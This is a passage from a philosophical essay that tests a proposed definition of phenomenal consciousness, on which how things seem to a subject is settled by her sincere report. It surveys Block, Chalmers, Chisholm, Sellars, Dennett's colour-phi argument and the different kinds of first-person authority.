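# Defining phenomenal consciousness by how things seem, and whether reports of seemings can be wrong

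## What is to be defined, and the definition proposed

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of mental life, such as what it is like for a person to have a headache or to watch an evening sky turn from orange to violet. Other processes in the body, such as hair growth, don't feel like anything. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the subject its stock phrase in 1974 when he wrote that there is something it is like to be a conscious organism. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, used the phrase and gave examples of conscious states, including the felt quality of redness, the sound of a clarinet, the smell of mothballs, pains and mental images. He held that these states are united only by there being something it is like to be in each of them.

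Most people grasp the idea of phenomenal consciousness quickly but cannot define it, which is awkward for research. Chalmers complained that papers on consciousness often open with the mystery of inner feeling and close with a theory of something more tractable, such as the ability to report one's mental states. One way to keep the topic fixed is to define phenomenal consciousness by how things seem to a subject, and to let the subject's own report settle how they seem. Whether that works depends partly on what the definition has to exclude.

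### Feeling and access

*On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) compares the word "consciousness" with a muddle in the early study of heat. Florentine experimenters of the seventeenth century used a single term, roughly "degree of heat", for what physicists now separate into heat and temperature. They ranked source A hotter than source B when they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but B hotter than A when they measured how much ice each melted in a given time.

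Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A state is access-conscious, roughly, when its content is available for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Someone looking at the evening sky can say that it is orange, infer that the sun has nearly set, and go to fetch a camera. These are all uses of access, while the way the orange looks is phenomenal. Block gives speech the least weight of the three uses because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

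In ordinary life, feeling and access occur together, so the case for separating them depends on unusual examples. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have blindsight: they say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet when made to guess, they can reliably tell whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block thinks these patients probably lack both kinds of consciousness of the line. He then imagines a "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt his own guesses, so that the knowledge that there is a line pops into his head, although he insists that he does not see it. This patient would have access without visual feeling, but nobody has found a real case.

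Block's example of feeling without access is someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On his reading, the person felt the noise all along but gained full access to it only at noon. Others will say the person did not feel the noise until noon. It is hard to see how asking the person could settle this, since a question at five to twelve would have drawn their attention to the drill.

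### Functional explanation and the hard problem

Access consciousness is a functional notion, because a state has it in virtue of what its content does in the system. That makes it a good target for functional explanation, which explains a state by its causes, its effects and its role in the system. Chalmers's example is the gene. Biologists looked for what stores hereditary information and passes it from one generation to the next, and found that DNA does. Someone who accepted this but objected that nobody had explained how DNA is a gene would have misunderstood the word "gene".

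Chalmers divides the problems of consciousness by whether specifying the mechanism that performs a function would solve them. It would solve the easy problems, which include explaining how a system discriminates stimuli, integrates information, focuses attention, controls its behaviour deliberately and reports on its own states. He guessed that working out the details would still take a century or two of difficult work. The hard problem is why performing these functions comes with any experience at all. Chalmers argues that someone who says "you have explained how the brain discriminates and reports red, but not why it feels like something to see it" has made no mistake about the meaning of a word.

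Chalmers applies the point to the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which the brain broadcasts selected information to many specialised processors that would otherwise work separately. He allows that this may well explain why people can report and use the information, but it leaves open why broadcasting should feel like anything. He concludes that an account of the function of experience would not by itself explain the experience, not that experience has no function.

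Philosophers illustrate the gap with the zombie, an imagined physical and functional duplicate of a person that has no phenomenal consciousness. A zombie with the brain state of a headache clutches its head, asks for aspirin and says that the pain is dreadful. Block uses a looser version, a robot that matches a person computationally but whose silicon brain supports no feeling. He thinks such a robot is conceptually possible, though he concedes that this is very controversial, and he holds that we know too little to judge whether a substitute without feeling could really perform the same functions. Even someone who doubts that zombies are possible can use the idea to describe what, if anything, a purely functional definition would leave out.

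### The proposal

An operational definition names a procedure whose outcome decides whether a term applies. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who gave the idea its classic statement in 1927, had a practical reason to care about it. He produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and because the existing gauges all failed, he had to work out new ways of measuring pressure. His most extreme formulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), was that we mean by a concept "nothing more than a set of operations". Philosophers now mostly regard that as a failed theory of meaning, but psychologists kept a milder version. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, operationalised hunger as the time since the last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed a measure he could control in an experiment. On the historian Uljana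 Feest's reading, scientists who give such definitions are specifying, partially and provisionally, which observations they will take as signs of the thing defined.

People who study consciousness have the same need, and they talk past one another even more. *Why it's so hard to talk about Consciousness*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, opens with an invented but recognisable exchange. One speaker insists that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, obviously exist. The other asks for a definition, and the first replies that the term is too basic to define but that everybody knows what it means. The second speaker doesn't know what it means, and they get no further. A procedure that both would accept might at least ensure that they were talking about the same thing.

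The proposal has two clauses:

1. A subject is phenomenally conscious when there is some way things seem to it.
2. The subject's sincere report settles how they seem.

Here, a seeming is whatever a person reports with "it seems to me that..." or "it looks...". Those words have several senses, and much will depend on which one we choose.

The two-lines illusion shows why the idea attracts people. Two horizontal lines of equal length lie one above the other. The upper line has ordinary arrowheads, with the fins folded back over the line, and the lower line has fins that splay outwards. The lower line looks longer, even after the viewer has measured both. A viewer who says that the lower line is longer is wrong, as a ruler will show. But if the viewer says only that it looks longer, measuring the lines does not seem to reveal a mistake, because it does not test how they look. The viewer appears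 able to report how the lines look to them, and nobody else appears able to correct that report.

Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, examines a close relative of this definition. When a red apple seems to be in front of him, the apple might be another colour under odd lighting, or he might be hallucinating and have nothing in front of him. Experience seems different, because if it appears to him that he is having an experience of some kind, then he is having one. Niikawa separates this weak claim from the strong claim that if it appears to a person that he is having a specific kind of experience, such as pain, he is always having that kind. The weak claim looks undeniable to him. He notes that the strong claim is now widely thought open to reasonable doubt, and suggests that a whisky drinker might judge that the flavour he is experiencing has no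 peaty element when it has one.

Clause 1 needs little more than the weak claim, but clause 2 concerns how things seem in detail, so it needs something much closer to the strong claim. The illusion of the two lines supports both clauses only because the report is so coarse. People report that one line looks longer than the other, and nobody has asked them by how much.

### Definition by example

The main rival definition does not use a procedure. Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* argues that the respectable ways of defining a term all fail for phenomenal consciousness. Nobody can analyse it into component concepts, as a rectangle can be analysed into right angles and four sides, without begging the question against those who reject the analysis. A definition by function, like that of the heart as the organ that pumps blood, needs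 agreement on what phenomenal consciousness does, and there is none. Synonyms such as "qualia" are disputed in the same ways.

So he defines it by example. His positive examples include the swarm of colours you notice when you press the heels of your palms against your closed eyes, picturing the Eiffel Tower, remembering the fear that followed a near-accident on the road, and dreams. His negative examples include the absorption of fat in the intestines, the standing knowledge that six times four is twenty-four, a plan to stop for lunch at 11:45 while one is thinking of something else, and an image that an experimenter flashes for a few milliseconds and then masks with another. Phenomenal consciousness is the feature most obvious to ordinary folk psychology that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. One can teach "furniture" in the same way, with tables, chairs and lamps as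 positive examples and doors, sinks and vacuum cleaners as negative ones, and a learner will go on to classify a dresser correctly without an analysis of furniture.

Schwitzgebel calls the definition innocent, meaning that people can accept it without accepting doubtful philosophical claims, such as that experiences are non-physical, private or beyond explanation, or that people know their own experiences infallibly. He is answering Keith Frankish, an illusionist. Illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not. Frankish argues that the concept either includes doubtful claims of this kind, in which case probably nothing fits it, or amounts only to something like a disposition to make certain judgements. Illusionists also have replies to the innocent definition.

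To keep the concept from shrinking, Schwitzgebel adds a "wonderfulness condition". A good definition must let us wonder, at least briefly, how phenomenal consciousness relates to function and to matter, or whether a snail has any. We can wonder even if the answer is already fixed. For example, before doing the algebra, one can wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the x-axis, even though it never does.

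Schwitzgebel's definition would fail if the positive examples shared nothing important, or if two equally obvious features fit them. He accepts that risk and thinks it small. A more practical limitation is that the definition doesn't help an experimenter who has just flashed a faint shape at a volunteer decide whether the volunteer saw it. The two-clause proposal does help with this, but it isn't innocent. Schwitzgebel specifically warns against explaining phenomenal consciousness as the events with which we are "most directly and infallibly acquainted", and clause 2, taken at full strength, comes very close to doing so.

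### Four tests

One test of the proposal is whether it picks out the right thing. The blindsight patient reports seeing nothing, and clause 2 classifies him as most people expect. The superblindsight patient is a harder case. He will sincerely say that there seems to be a line on his blind side but that he does not see it, so a careless reading of "seems" would credit him with a visual feeling he denies having. The test also raises a problem that the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out about operationalism generally: if a procedure is the whole meaning of a term, the procedure is automatically valid, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it measures the right thing. A defender who wants the proposal to pass the test, and not merely to abolish it, needs some independent way to identify phenomenal consciousness, and Schwitzgebel's examples are the obvious source.

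The proposal also has to be usable. Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, observes that a science of consciousness must start from some instances, and he lists verbal reports, deliberate discriminations such as pressing a button, planned action, and later conscious memory as the evidence researchers accept for them. He treats each as defeasible, meaning that further findings could overrule it. Block, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, also begins from clear cases, in which subjects are completely confident and there is no reason to doubt their authority. Clause 2 turns that sensible starting point into a rule, which is easy to follow for an articulate adult in a laboratory. For infants, animals and people who have lost their speech, clause 1 may well be true, but clause 2 gives us no way to find out.

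Clause 1 is also circular if "things seem some way to her" just means "she feels some way". Niikawa makes a related point about his own principle, "if it appears to us that we have phenomenal consciousness, then we have it", which he says conveys nothing until "phenomenal consciousness" already has a meaning. Block admitted in 1995 that he could not define phenomenal consciousness "in any remotely noncircular way", but he was not embarrassed, since he thought we can only point to it. Clause 1 still does rather well at explaining a strange term to a beginner through a familiar one, but it will not help someone who professes to understand neither. Reading "seems" as "judges" would remove the circularity but bring back the deflated concept that Schwitzgebel wanted to avoid.

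The hardest test for a definition may be whether it is neutral between theories. Shea argues that anyone who stipulates at the outset that experience and access always go together makes it impossible to discover that one can occur without the other. People first identified water as a clear, drinkable liquid, and they could later count ice as water only because they had not made being liquid part of the definition. If a subject's report settles how things seem, no experiment could show that the subject's experience included more than the report or contradicted it.

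Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, describes a broader dispute in which a neutral definition would have to avoid taking sides. Deflationists give armchair analyses of consciousness in terms of thought, representation or function. Phenomenal realists hold that consciousness is real and reject such analyses. Block, a realist, expressly allows that people's thinking about their own conscious states can be incomplete and mistaken. The strict form of clause 2 rules this out, so it excludes at least one leading realist position by definition.

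A looser reading might look neutral only because people who disagree could accept the same wording. The LessWrong essay gives the example of a man named John who tells you he has a headache, and says that the thing to explain is John's claim, since he could be lying. People disagree about what needs explaining in their own case. Some think it is still, more or less, "I claim to have experienced X", and others think it is "I experienced X". Both groups could accept the two clauses as they stand, the first because reports are public data and the second because they trust their own experience. They would disagree again as soon as somebody asked whether the report settles what the subject felt or only what the subject will say.

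## Choosing a sense of "seems"

Clause 1 of the definition can't be clearer than the word "seem". People use "seem", "look" and "appear" both to hedge a guess about an election and to describe a straight stick that looks bent in water. If these are different states, the definition needs to specify which one clause 1 is about.

### Three uses of "appears"

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm sorted the uses of "seems" in his 1957 book *Perceiving*. *The Phenomenal Use of 'Look' and Perceptual Representation* (Brogaard 2014) explains his scheme and the later arguments about it.

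In the epistemic use, the speaker hedges a belief. Chisholm (1964), in *The Myth of the Given*, gives the example of someone saying that General de Gaulle seems to have been successful. He probably means only that he believes it, or leans towards believing it, and "seems" lets him back down if de Gaulle turns out to have failed. Brogaard's test is that an epistemic appearance goes away when a rational person learns better. If you hear on the radio that a flood is coming, it may look to you as if you ought to evacuate. Once you hear that the warning was a hoax, it stops looking that way.

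In the comparative use, the speaker says that a thing appears the way things of some kind appear in some conditions. "That looks like a pig" can mean that it looks the way one would expect a pig to look, even if the speaker knows it is a rock. The comparison doesn't describe the look itself, so a listener who had never seen a pig would learn little from it.

The noncomparative use is supposed to describe the look itself. Chisholm quotes Augustine, who thought no sceptic could refute a man who says he knows that a thing appears white to him, or tastes sweet. Such a man need not be hedging, just as a patient who tells the eye doctor that the letters on the chart now appear to run together doesn't suspect that they really do. On Chisholm's reading, Augustine's man isn't comparing the thing with anything either. The philosopher Frank Jackson later called this the phenomenal use. A viewer who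 has measured the two lines and says that the lower one still looks longer is apparently using "looks" in this way.

Not everyone believes that there is such a use. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach held that "this appears white" compares a present object with one seen earlier, and that without the comparison the sentence would be empty, as if the speaker had merely given the object a number. Chisholm agreed that telling someone else how things appear requires relating the appearance to something familiar, but he saw no reason why a person could not think about a present appearance without comparing it with anything. He also pointed out that one can say, without redundancy, that white things normally appear white. If "appear white" always meant "appear the way white things normally appear", that sentence would mean only that white things normally appear the way they normally appear.

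A more recent doubter, the philosopher Mike Martin, holds that someone who says a half-submerged stick looks bent may simply be saying that it strikes him the way bent things normally do. Brogaard answers that comparing how things look requires that they look some way. "John looks like Michael Jackson" means that there is some way Jackson looks and that John looks that way too, and "looks that way" is not a further comparison. This answer seems right, but it doesn't show that anyone can put the way something looks into words.

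That matters for clause 2, which relies on words. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, connects the noncomparative use with what he calls a pure phenomenal concept, which picks out a felt quality by its own nature. He connects the comparative use with a relational concept, such as "the quality that red things typically cause in me". He illustrates the difference with Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she finally sees something red, she learns that red things cause an experience like *this*, which she could not have worked out by thinking about "whatever red things cause". A woman whose experiences of red and green had been the reverse of other people's since birth would still call ripe tomatoes red, and would say "it looks red to me" whenever her neighbours would.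 Her report would be true as a comparison with other red things, but a researcher could not learn from it whether her experience has the same quality as her neighbours'.

The researcher also cannot tell from the grammar which use a subject has in mind. Brogaard gives the example of someone remarking that the American footballer Michael Vick "looks unwell but ready to go". The remark does not contain the word "like", but the speaker may well be comparing him with people who are sick and with people who are about to play.

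Chisholm noticed another problem that affects the wording of clause 1. "Appears" needs a grammatical subject, a thing that appears, and in a dream or hallucination there may be no such thing. He proposed the deliberately clumsy "I am appeared white to" instead. If we read "things seem some way to her" the same way, she can satisfy the clause even when nothing is there to appear to her.

### The necktie shop

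In the 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", Wilfrid Sellars examined "looks" by asking how people come to use the word. He imagined John, a young man who works in a necktie shop, has learned the colour words in the usual way, and has only ever seen things in normal light. After electric lighting is invented, John has it installed in the shop. When his neighbour Jim comes in to buy a tie, John offers him a green one. Jim tells him it isn't green and takes him outside, where John sees that it is blue. John first thinks the tie was green in the shop and changed colour on the way out, but Jim persuades him that ties don't change colour like that.

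Back under the lamps, John is still inclined to say "this is green", but he knows that it would be false. He learns to stifle the remark and to say, when a customer asks, that the tie is blue. Eventually he learns to say that it *looks* green.

According to Sellars, John's experience in the shop prompts the claim that the tie is green, just as seeing a green tie would. If John says he sees that the tie is green, he ascribes this claim to his experience and endorses it, whereas if he says the tie looks green, he ascribes it without endorsing it. Sellars concluded that "it looks green" does not report some more minimal fact that John had been noticing all along. John can also endorse more or less of the claim. "The tie over there looks green" still commits him to there being a tie, while "it looks as though there were a green tie over there" does not.

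The account fits the two lines well. The viewer's experience evokes the claim that the lower line is longer, but because she has measured the lines, she does not endorse it. The account also explains why her report seemed so safe, since she has said nothing about the lines that measurement could refute. But she has said that her experience contains this claim, and nothing in the story of the tie guarantees that she is right about that.

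Sellars also took the story to show that a person must understand "is green" before she can understand "looks green", since John has no reason to hold back until he knows what colour the tie is and in what light to judge it. If clause 1 used "seems" in this sense, nothing would seem any way to a newborn baby, who doesn't know what it is for a thing to be green. Few people would accept a definition with that result. Sellars did not think the experience consists only of the claim. He allowed that when a tie looks green to someone, there is also what philosophers had called a visual impression, and he spent much of the rest of the essay trying to explain it.

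### A belief, a pull or something else

In epistemology, Michael Huemer defends phenomenal conservatism, the principle that if it seems to someone that something is the case, she has at least some justification for believing it unless she has some reason to doubt it. Whether this is plausible depends on what kind of state a seeming is. In *Seemings as Sui Generis*, McAllister considers the candidates, usually testing them against the same pair of lines, known as the Müller-Lyer illusion.

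The simplest candidate is a belief, but the viewer who has used a ruler doesn't believe that the lower line is longer, even though it seems so to her. One could insist that she believes both that the lines differ and that they do not, but McAllister objects that this would make everyone who looks at the illusion knowingly irrational. He adds that people hold beliefs to standards that they don't apply to seemings. A man walking past a roulette table does nothing wrong if it seems to him that the ball will land on red, but others can fairly criticise him if he believes that it will with no better support than the feeling.

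Quilty-Dunn, in *Believing in Perceiving*, thinks philosophers were too quick to reject explaining how things seem in terms of belief. His example is the Ames room, a trick room in which a woman looks nearly twice as tall as a man who is just farther away. He argues that perception automatically produces beliefs that people cannot cancel at will. Such a belief can persist beside a considered belief that contradicts it, even though the person doesn't endorse it. He supports this partly with experiments suggesting that people passively accept the claims they think about, even when they sincerely deny having accepted them.

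This greatly weakens the charge of irrationality, because it would be odd to blame someone for a belief that she cannot switch off. But "belief" now covers states that the believer disowns, which stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. On the theory Quilty-Dunn defends, the experience of seeing the room consists of both a sensory state and the belief that it causes.

A weaker candidate is an inclination to believe. The philosopher Ernest Sosa describes it as a felt pull, like the pull of conflicting considerations when we are making up our minds. McAllister reports that when he looks at the two lines, knowing the trick, he feels no pull at all towards thinking they are unequal. Joshua Earlenbaugh and Bernard Molyneux think the informed viewer's inclination has been outweighed, as when a dieter is inclined to eat a cake but more strongly inclined not to, and so has no net inclination to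 eat it. McAllister replies that wanting cake on a diet feels like a battle to him, and looking at the lines does not. Samuel Taylor, who defends the inclination view, finds it odd to say that something seems true but that one doesn't feel at all compelled to believe it, but McAllister does not find this odd.

At this point, both sides are reporting whether they find a faint pull in their own minds, and they disagree. Their minds may differ, but the disagreement is not encouraging for anyone who hoped that reports would settle such questions.

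A stronger objection to the inclination view doesn't depend on anyone's introspection of the lines. A Kansas City Chiefs fan may be inclined to believe that they will win the Super Bowl because he badly wants them to, even though it seems to him that they will lose. So only some inclinations could be seemings, presumably those that aim at the truth. McAllister argues that the best way to pick these out is as the inclinations that arise because a claim already strikes the person as true, but this brings back the state that the inclination was meant to replace.

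On a more recent proposal, it seems to a person that p when she takes herself to have evidence for p. The case of the two lines is a weaker objection to this proposal, since the viewer could say that her eyes give her some evidence that the lower line is longer and that the ruler gives her better evidence that it is not. McAllister instead considers a helium balloon floating in the middle of a stationary car. When the driver accelerates, the balloon moves towards the front. Someone who understands the physics takes herself to have excellent evidence for this, but it may still seem to her that the balloon will go backwards. He also notes that wood can seem rough to a carpenter who runs her hand along it without thinking about her evidence or her own mind.

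Huemer, McAllister and Cullison, in *What are seemings?*, conclude that a seeming is a distinct kind of attitude. Like a belief, it has a claim as its content, but it also presents that claim as true with a characteristic force, which William Tolhurst called "the feel of truth". This view allows for known illusions, because a person can have a seeming without believing what it presents.

Farley, in *Seemings and Moore's Paradox*, adds an argument from language. G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", although both halves could be true. It is sensible to say "The stick is straight, but it does not seem to me that it's straight" when the stick is in water. But if the second half is replaced with "I don't believe that it's straight", the sentence becomes absurd in Moore's way. Farley argues that the same happens with "I'm not inclined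 to believe that it's straight" and with "I don't believe that I have evidence that it's straight". So "it seems to me that" does not mean the same as "I believe that", "I'm inclined to believe that" or "I believe that I have evidence that".

A reductionist might not be troubled by this, since water is H₂O even though "water" and "H₂O" aren't synonyms. Farley answers that once analyses of the word have failed, we have no good reason to expect a reduction of the state to succeed. This puts the burden of proof on the reductionist but doesn't settle the matter. Byerly argues that the two main reasons for positing seemings as a distinct kind of state are insufficient, and suggests looking instead at what makes statements about seemings true.

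Even if the own-kind view is right, it helps clause 1 less than one might hope. Its defenders apply "seems" to thoughts as well as to sights. For example, it seems to most people who consider it that everything is identical to itself, and McAllister points out that no sensations accompany this seeming. A subject could therefore satisfy clause 1 without any sensory appearance. The view also holds that a state is a seeming partly because it *feels* a certain way, so asking what "feels" means leads back to the circularity that Niikawa and Block admit.

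Some defenders of the view also separate the seeming from the sensation that comes with it. Farley describes Chris Tucker's example, in which Tucker and a stranger both look at Tucker's wife. Only Tucker's experience presents her as his wife, but Tucker thinks the two men have the same mental picture, so he treats the picture and the recognition as different states. Elijah Chudnoff and David DiDomenico reply that nobody has given a good reason to think the pictures are the same. A husband's experience might differ from a stranger's throughout, though the two would overlap a good deal.

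### Really seeming

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett denies that something's really seeming a certain way to you is a separate state from your judging that it does. He argues this most clearly in a dialogue with an invented objector, Otto, who supposes that judging that something seems pink to you differs from its really seeming pink to you. Dennett replies that there is "no such phenomenon as really seeming" over and above judging, in one way or another, that something is the case. Otto can point to more and more detail in what he experiences, and Dennett will grant all of it, but only as "more text", further things that Otto is moved to judge and say.

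*Appearance and Reality* (2014), a short blog post that quotes the exchange, objects that if "it seems that p" means "I believe that p", then "p seems to be true but is actually false" means "I believe that p but it is false", which makes no sense. This is Moore's absurdity again. The objection would be decisive if Dennett meant considered belief, but he wrote "in one way or another", which leaves room for the viewer's visual system to have settled on "longer" even though the viewer has measured the lines and believes they are equal. His view then comes close to Quilty-Dunn's account of belief, but without the sensory state.

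One of Dennett's examples in support of the view that judging is enough is a room papered with identical photographs of Marilyn Monroe. A person who walks in sees at once that there are hundreds of them, all the same, even though vision away from the centre of gaze is too coarse to tell most of them from blobs. In *Living on the Edge*, a reply to critics of *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett (1993) argues that the visitor can say she is conscious of a vast regular array of sharp Marilyns, but has no authority to say whether some component of her consciousness corresponds to each one. Her brain may simply have concluded that the rest are the same, without drawing them in.

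The best-known example comes from experiments on apparent motion. When two small spots flash briefly in quick succession, a short distance apart, people see a single spot move from the first place to the second. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours. Kolers and Michael von Grünau tested this and published the result in 1976. When a green spot follows a red one, the moving spot seems to start out red and abruptly turn green about halfway along. Researchers call this effect colour phi.

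Goodman was puzzled that the spot seems to change colour before it reaches the second place. The brain has no information that a green spot will appear, or where, until the second flash, so it cannot have produced the moving, colour-changing spot before then.

In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two ways a brain might bring this about. The Orwellian history is named after the Ministry of Truth in *1984*, which rewrote records. In this history, the subject is conscious of a stationary red spot and then a stationary green one, and a fraction of a second later her memory replaces them with a moving spot that changed colour. The Stalinesque history is named after Stalin's show trials, which staged false events. Here the brain holds back the red spot until it has registered the green one, makes up the movement in between, and only then lets the false sequence into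 consciousness.

Over longer periods the difference is clear. Suppose that on Monday somebody tampers with your brain so that you remember a woman in a hat at Sunday's party. Everyone can agree that you had no experience of her on Sunday. With colour phi, the subject would give the same report, with the same conviction that she saw the spot move, whichever history is true. An experimenter might ask her to press a button the instant she experiences red. If she presses it as quickly as she does when no green spot follows, that seems to be evidence that her experience of red was not delayed. The Stalinesque theorist can reply that she pressed the button before she was conscious of the spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that neither the subject nor the experimenter could ever tell the two histories apart, and that there is no difference between them.

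That last step depends on their claim that consciousness has no theatre, no place in the brain where everything comes together for an audience. If it had one, there would be a fact about whether the false movement was on the stage or only in the memory of it. They argue instead that different parts of the brain settle different features at different times, and that once a feature is settled, nothing needs to present it again.

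The brain also need not settle things in the order it represents them as happening. They compare this to letters in the British Empire before the telegraph. British soldiers died at the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after diplomats in Belgium had signed the peace. Suppose news of the battle reached Calcutta some days before news of the treaty. The commander there could still tell from the dates on the letters that the treaty came first. In the same way, the brain can reach the verdict "it moved, and changed colour on the way" after both flashes, even though the verdict is about the time between them. On their view, the brain need not then fill in the intervening motion and colour change for anyone to watch.

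Dennett called this position "first-person operationalism" because it rules out in principle that a subject could be conscious of something without believing that she was. It is close to the present proposal, and it is what the proposal amounts to if "seems" means "judges". On that reading, how things seem to the subject is just how she judges them to be, so her judgement is not evidence of some further fact.

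### The realist reply

People who believe in real seeming can accept everything in the experiment. They may say that one of the two histories is true although we will never have evidence to show which, and that to conclude otherwise is to confuse what we can find out with what happened. Carman (2007), in *Dennett on seeming*, is more conciliatory, holding that the testimony Dennett relies on shows only that sensory appearances are indeterminate on a small scale. There may be no exact moment when the spot began to look green, but it does not follow that its looking green was a judgement.

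The most direct reply, though, is to compare two cases. One woman looks at the two lines for the first time and judges that the lower one is longer. Another has never seen them, but makes the same judgement because a friend told her so. Something is present in the first case that is missing in the second. Dennett would say that the first woman makes many more judgements, about the angle of the fins, the gap between the lines and so on, and that these and their effects on her make up the whole difference. Adding detail to the example does not easily refute him, since every detail she mentions becomes another judgement. The realist objects that the lines already looked a certain way to her before she mentioned anything.

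Dennett qualified his view when the philosopher John Foster described it as making consciousness purely a matter of acquiring beliefs or making judgements. Dennett replied that this was not quite right, because states of all sorts have effects that help to constitute consciousness, and the way pain disrupts what one is doing is not in itself a judgement. His account still did not allow for what Foster called non-cognitive presentation. Foster agreed that materialists could not accommodate it, and gave up materialism. A realist need not do the same, at least on Chalmers's classification, where phenomenal realists include many materialists who hold that conscious states are physical although our concepts of them are not.

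### Judging without feeling, and feeling without judging

A person who says "it seems to me that the lower line is longer" might be reporting either of two things. One is a *propositional seeming*, which is an attitude towards a claim, such as judging or being inclined to judge that the lines differ. The other is a *phenomenal presentation*, which is the felt appearance itself, whether or not she judges anything about it. The two normally occur together when someone looks at an unfamiliar picture in good light, which is probably why we use one word for both.

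Propositional seeming without presentation is easy to find outside perception. It can seem to a historian that de Gaulle was successful without anything looking any way to her. The disputed cases involve judgements about something in front of the person's eyes. Block's superblindsight patient would be one, but the patient is imagined, so the case shows only that propositional seeming without presentation makes sense there, not that it happens. If judging is a matter of functional role, a zombie would be the extreme case, since it would sincerely judge that the lower line looks longer.

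There may also be presentations without propositional seemings. Farley holds that tickles and itches have no claim as their content, which would make an itch one example. One might answer that an itch at least makes it seem that something is wrong with the skin. The pneumatic drill that went unnoticed until noon is another candidate, though only on Block's reading. A glance at a speckled hen may be a third, if it presents more speckles than the viewer makes any judgement about. Dennett would reject all three cases as described. So would some philosophers who accept that experience is real. Higher-order thought theorists hold that a state feels like something only when the subject has a suitable thought about it, and others take presentation to be a kind of representation.

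The known illusion is an intermediate case. The informed viewer no longer judges that the lines differ, so anyone who takes propositional seeming to be considered judgement will say that she has the presentation without the propositional seeming. Someone who counts automatic beliefs, or a distinct kind of attitude, as propositional seemings will say that she still has both. The table gives the result for each sense of "seems" when the viewer has measured the lines and knows that they are equal.

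| Sense of "seems" | Does the lower line seem longer to her? | What clause 1 then means |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic: a hedged belief or inclination to believe | No, unless an outweighed inclination counts | The subject believes something or leans towards it |
| Comparative | Yes: it looks the way longer lines normally look | Something appears to the subject as things of some kind do |
| Sellars's "looks" | Yes: her experience contains the claim, and she does not endorse it | The subject's experience draws some claim from her |
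| An attitude of its own kind | Yes: the claim still feels true to her, and she does not believe it | Some claim, possibly an abstract one, feels true to the subject |
| Dennett's judging | Yes, if an automatic verdict counts as judging | The subject, or some process in her, judges something to be the case |
| Phenomenal presentation (Chisholm's noncomparative use) | Yes: it looks longer, whatever she judges | There is some felt appearance for the subject, which is what "phenomenally conscious" already meant |

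## Choosing how much authority a report has

According to clause 2, the subject's sincere report settles how things seem to her, but "settles" can mean different things. A cricket umpire settles whether a batsman is out, and the decision stands even if a replay shows it was wrong. A couple who say "I do" at the right moment settle whether they are married, and they can't get it wrong, because saying it marries them. A ruler settles which of two lines is longer only because rulers are reliable, and a better instrument could show that it was wrong. People who insist that you can't be wrong about how things seem to you often think reports have the couple's kind of authority, but their arguments would show only that reports have the umpire's or the ruler's.

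### Four kinds of authority

Philosophers have separate words for these ideas but don't all use them the same way. Suppose a woman believes and reports that the lower of the two lines looks longer to her.

- Her belief is *infallible* if it could not be false: necessarily, if she believes that the line looks longer to her, it does.
- It is *indubitable* if she cannot doubt it, either because her mind won't let her or because she could never have a good reason to.
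- It is *incorrigible* if nobody could be justified in overruling it, whether or not it is true.
- The state she reports is *self-intimating* if she could not be in it without knowing that she was.

If beliefs about headaches are infallible, everyone who believes she has a headache has one. If headaches are self-intimating, everyone who has a headache knows it. Either can be true without the other. If nobody ever missed a headache but nervous people sometimes mistook a tight scalp for one, headaches would be self-intimating but beliefs about them would not be infallible. The belief "I have at least one belief" is infallible, because anyone who holds it has a belief. But having a belief is probably not self-intimating, since a dog that believes its dinner is in the bowl probably has no view about its beliefs.

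An infallible belief can also be easy to doubt. The belief that 91 is 7 times 13 could not have been false, yet many people would hesitate over it because 91 looks like a prime number. A child who guessed the answer would have an infallible belief, by this definition, but no authority about arithmetic. So proving that a belief could not be false doesn't show that the believer is well placed to know. Nor does being unable to doubt something make it true. A man with Capgras delusion may find it impossible to doubt that an impostor has replaced his wife.

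Reports of dreams are nearly incorrigible, but they are not infallible. If a man says there was a horse in last night's dream, he may well be mistaken, since people forget and reshape dreams soon after waking, but nobody else has evidence to contradict him. Conversely, people can be justified in rejecting a theorem that could not have been false, for example if three good referees each find what appears to be a fatal error in a correct proof.

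The philosopher Charles Raff distinguished three types of incorrigibility, none of which fits the definition used here. A statement is Type 1 if, necessarily, it is true whenever someone sincerely makes it. It is Type 2 if, necessarily, it is true whenever someone believes it. It is Type 3 if, necessarily, someone believes it whenever it is true. Types 1 and 2 are forms of infallibility. Type 3 is close to self-intimation, but it requires only belief, not knowledge.

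Type 1 differs from Type 2 because people can fail to say what they believe. A learner of English who mixes up "itch" and "tickle" may sincerely say that his arm tickles when he believes that it itches. His statement is wrong even if his belief could not be. Clause 2 is about reports, so an infallible version of it would need Type 1, which is harder to establish. An experimenter who applies clause 2 will usually rely on Type 3 as well, because she will record that a volunteer who mentioned no flash experienced none. Block's unnoticed pneumatic drill is a problem for that inference even if people never err in what they report.

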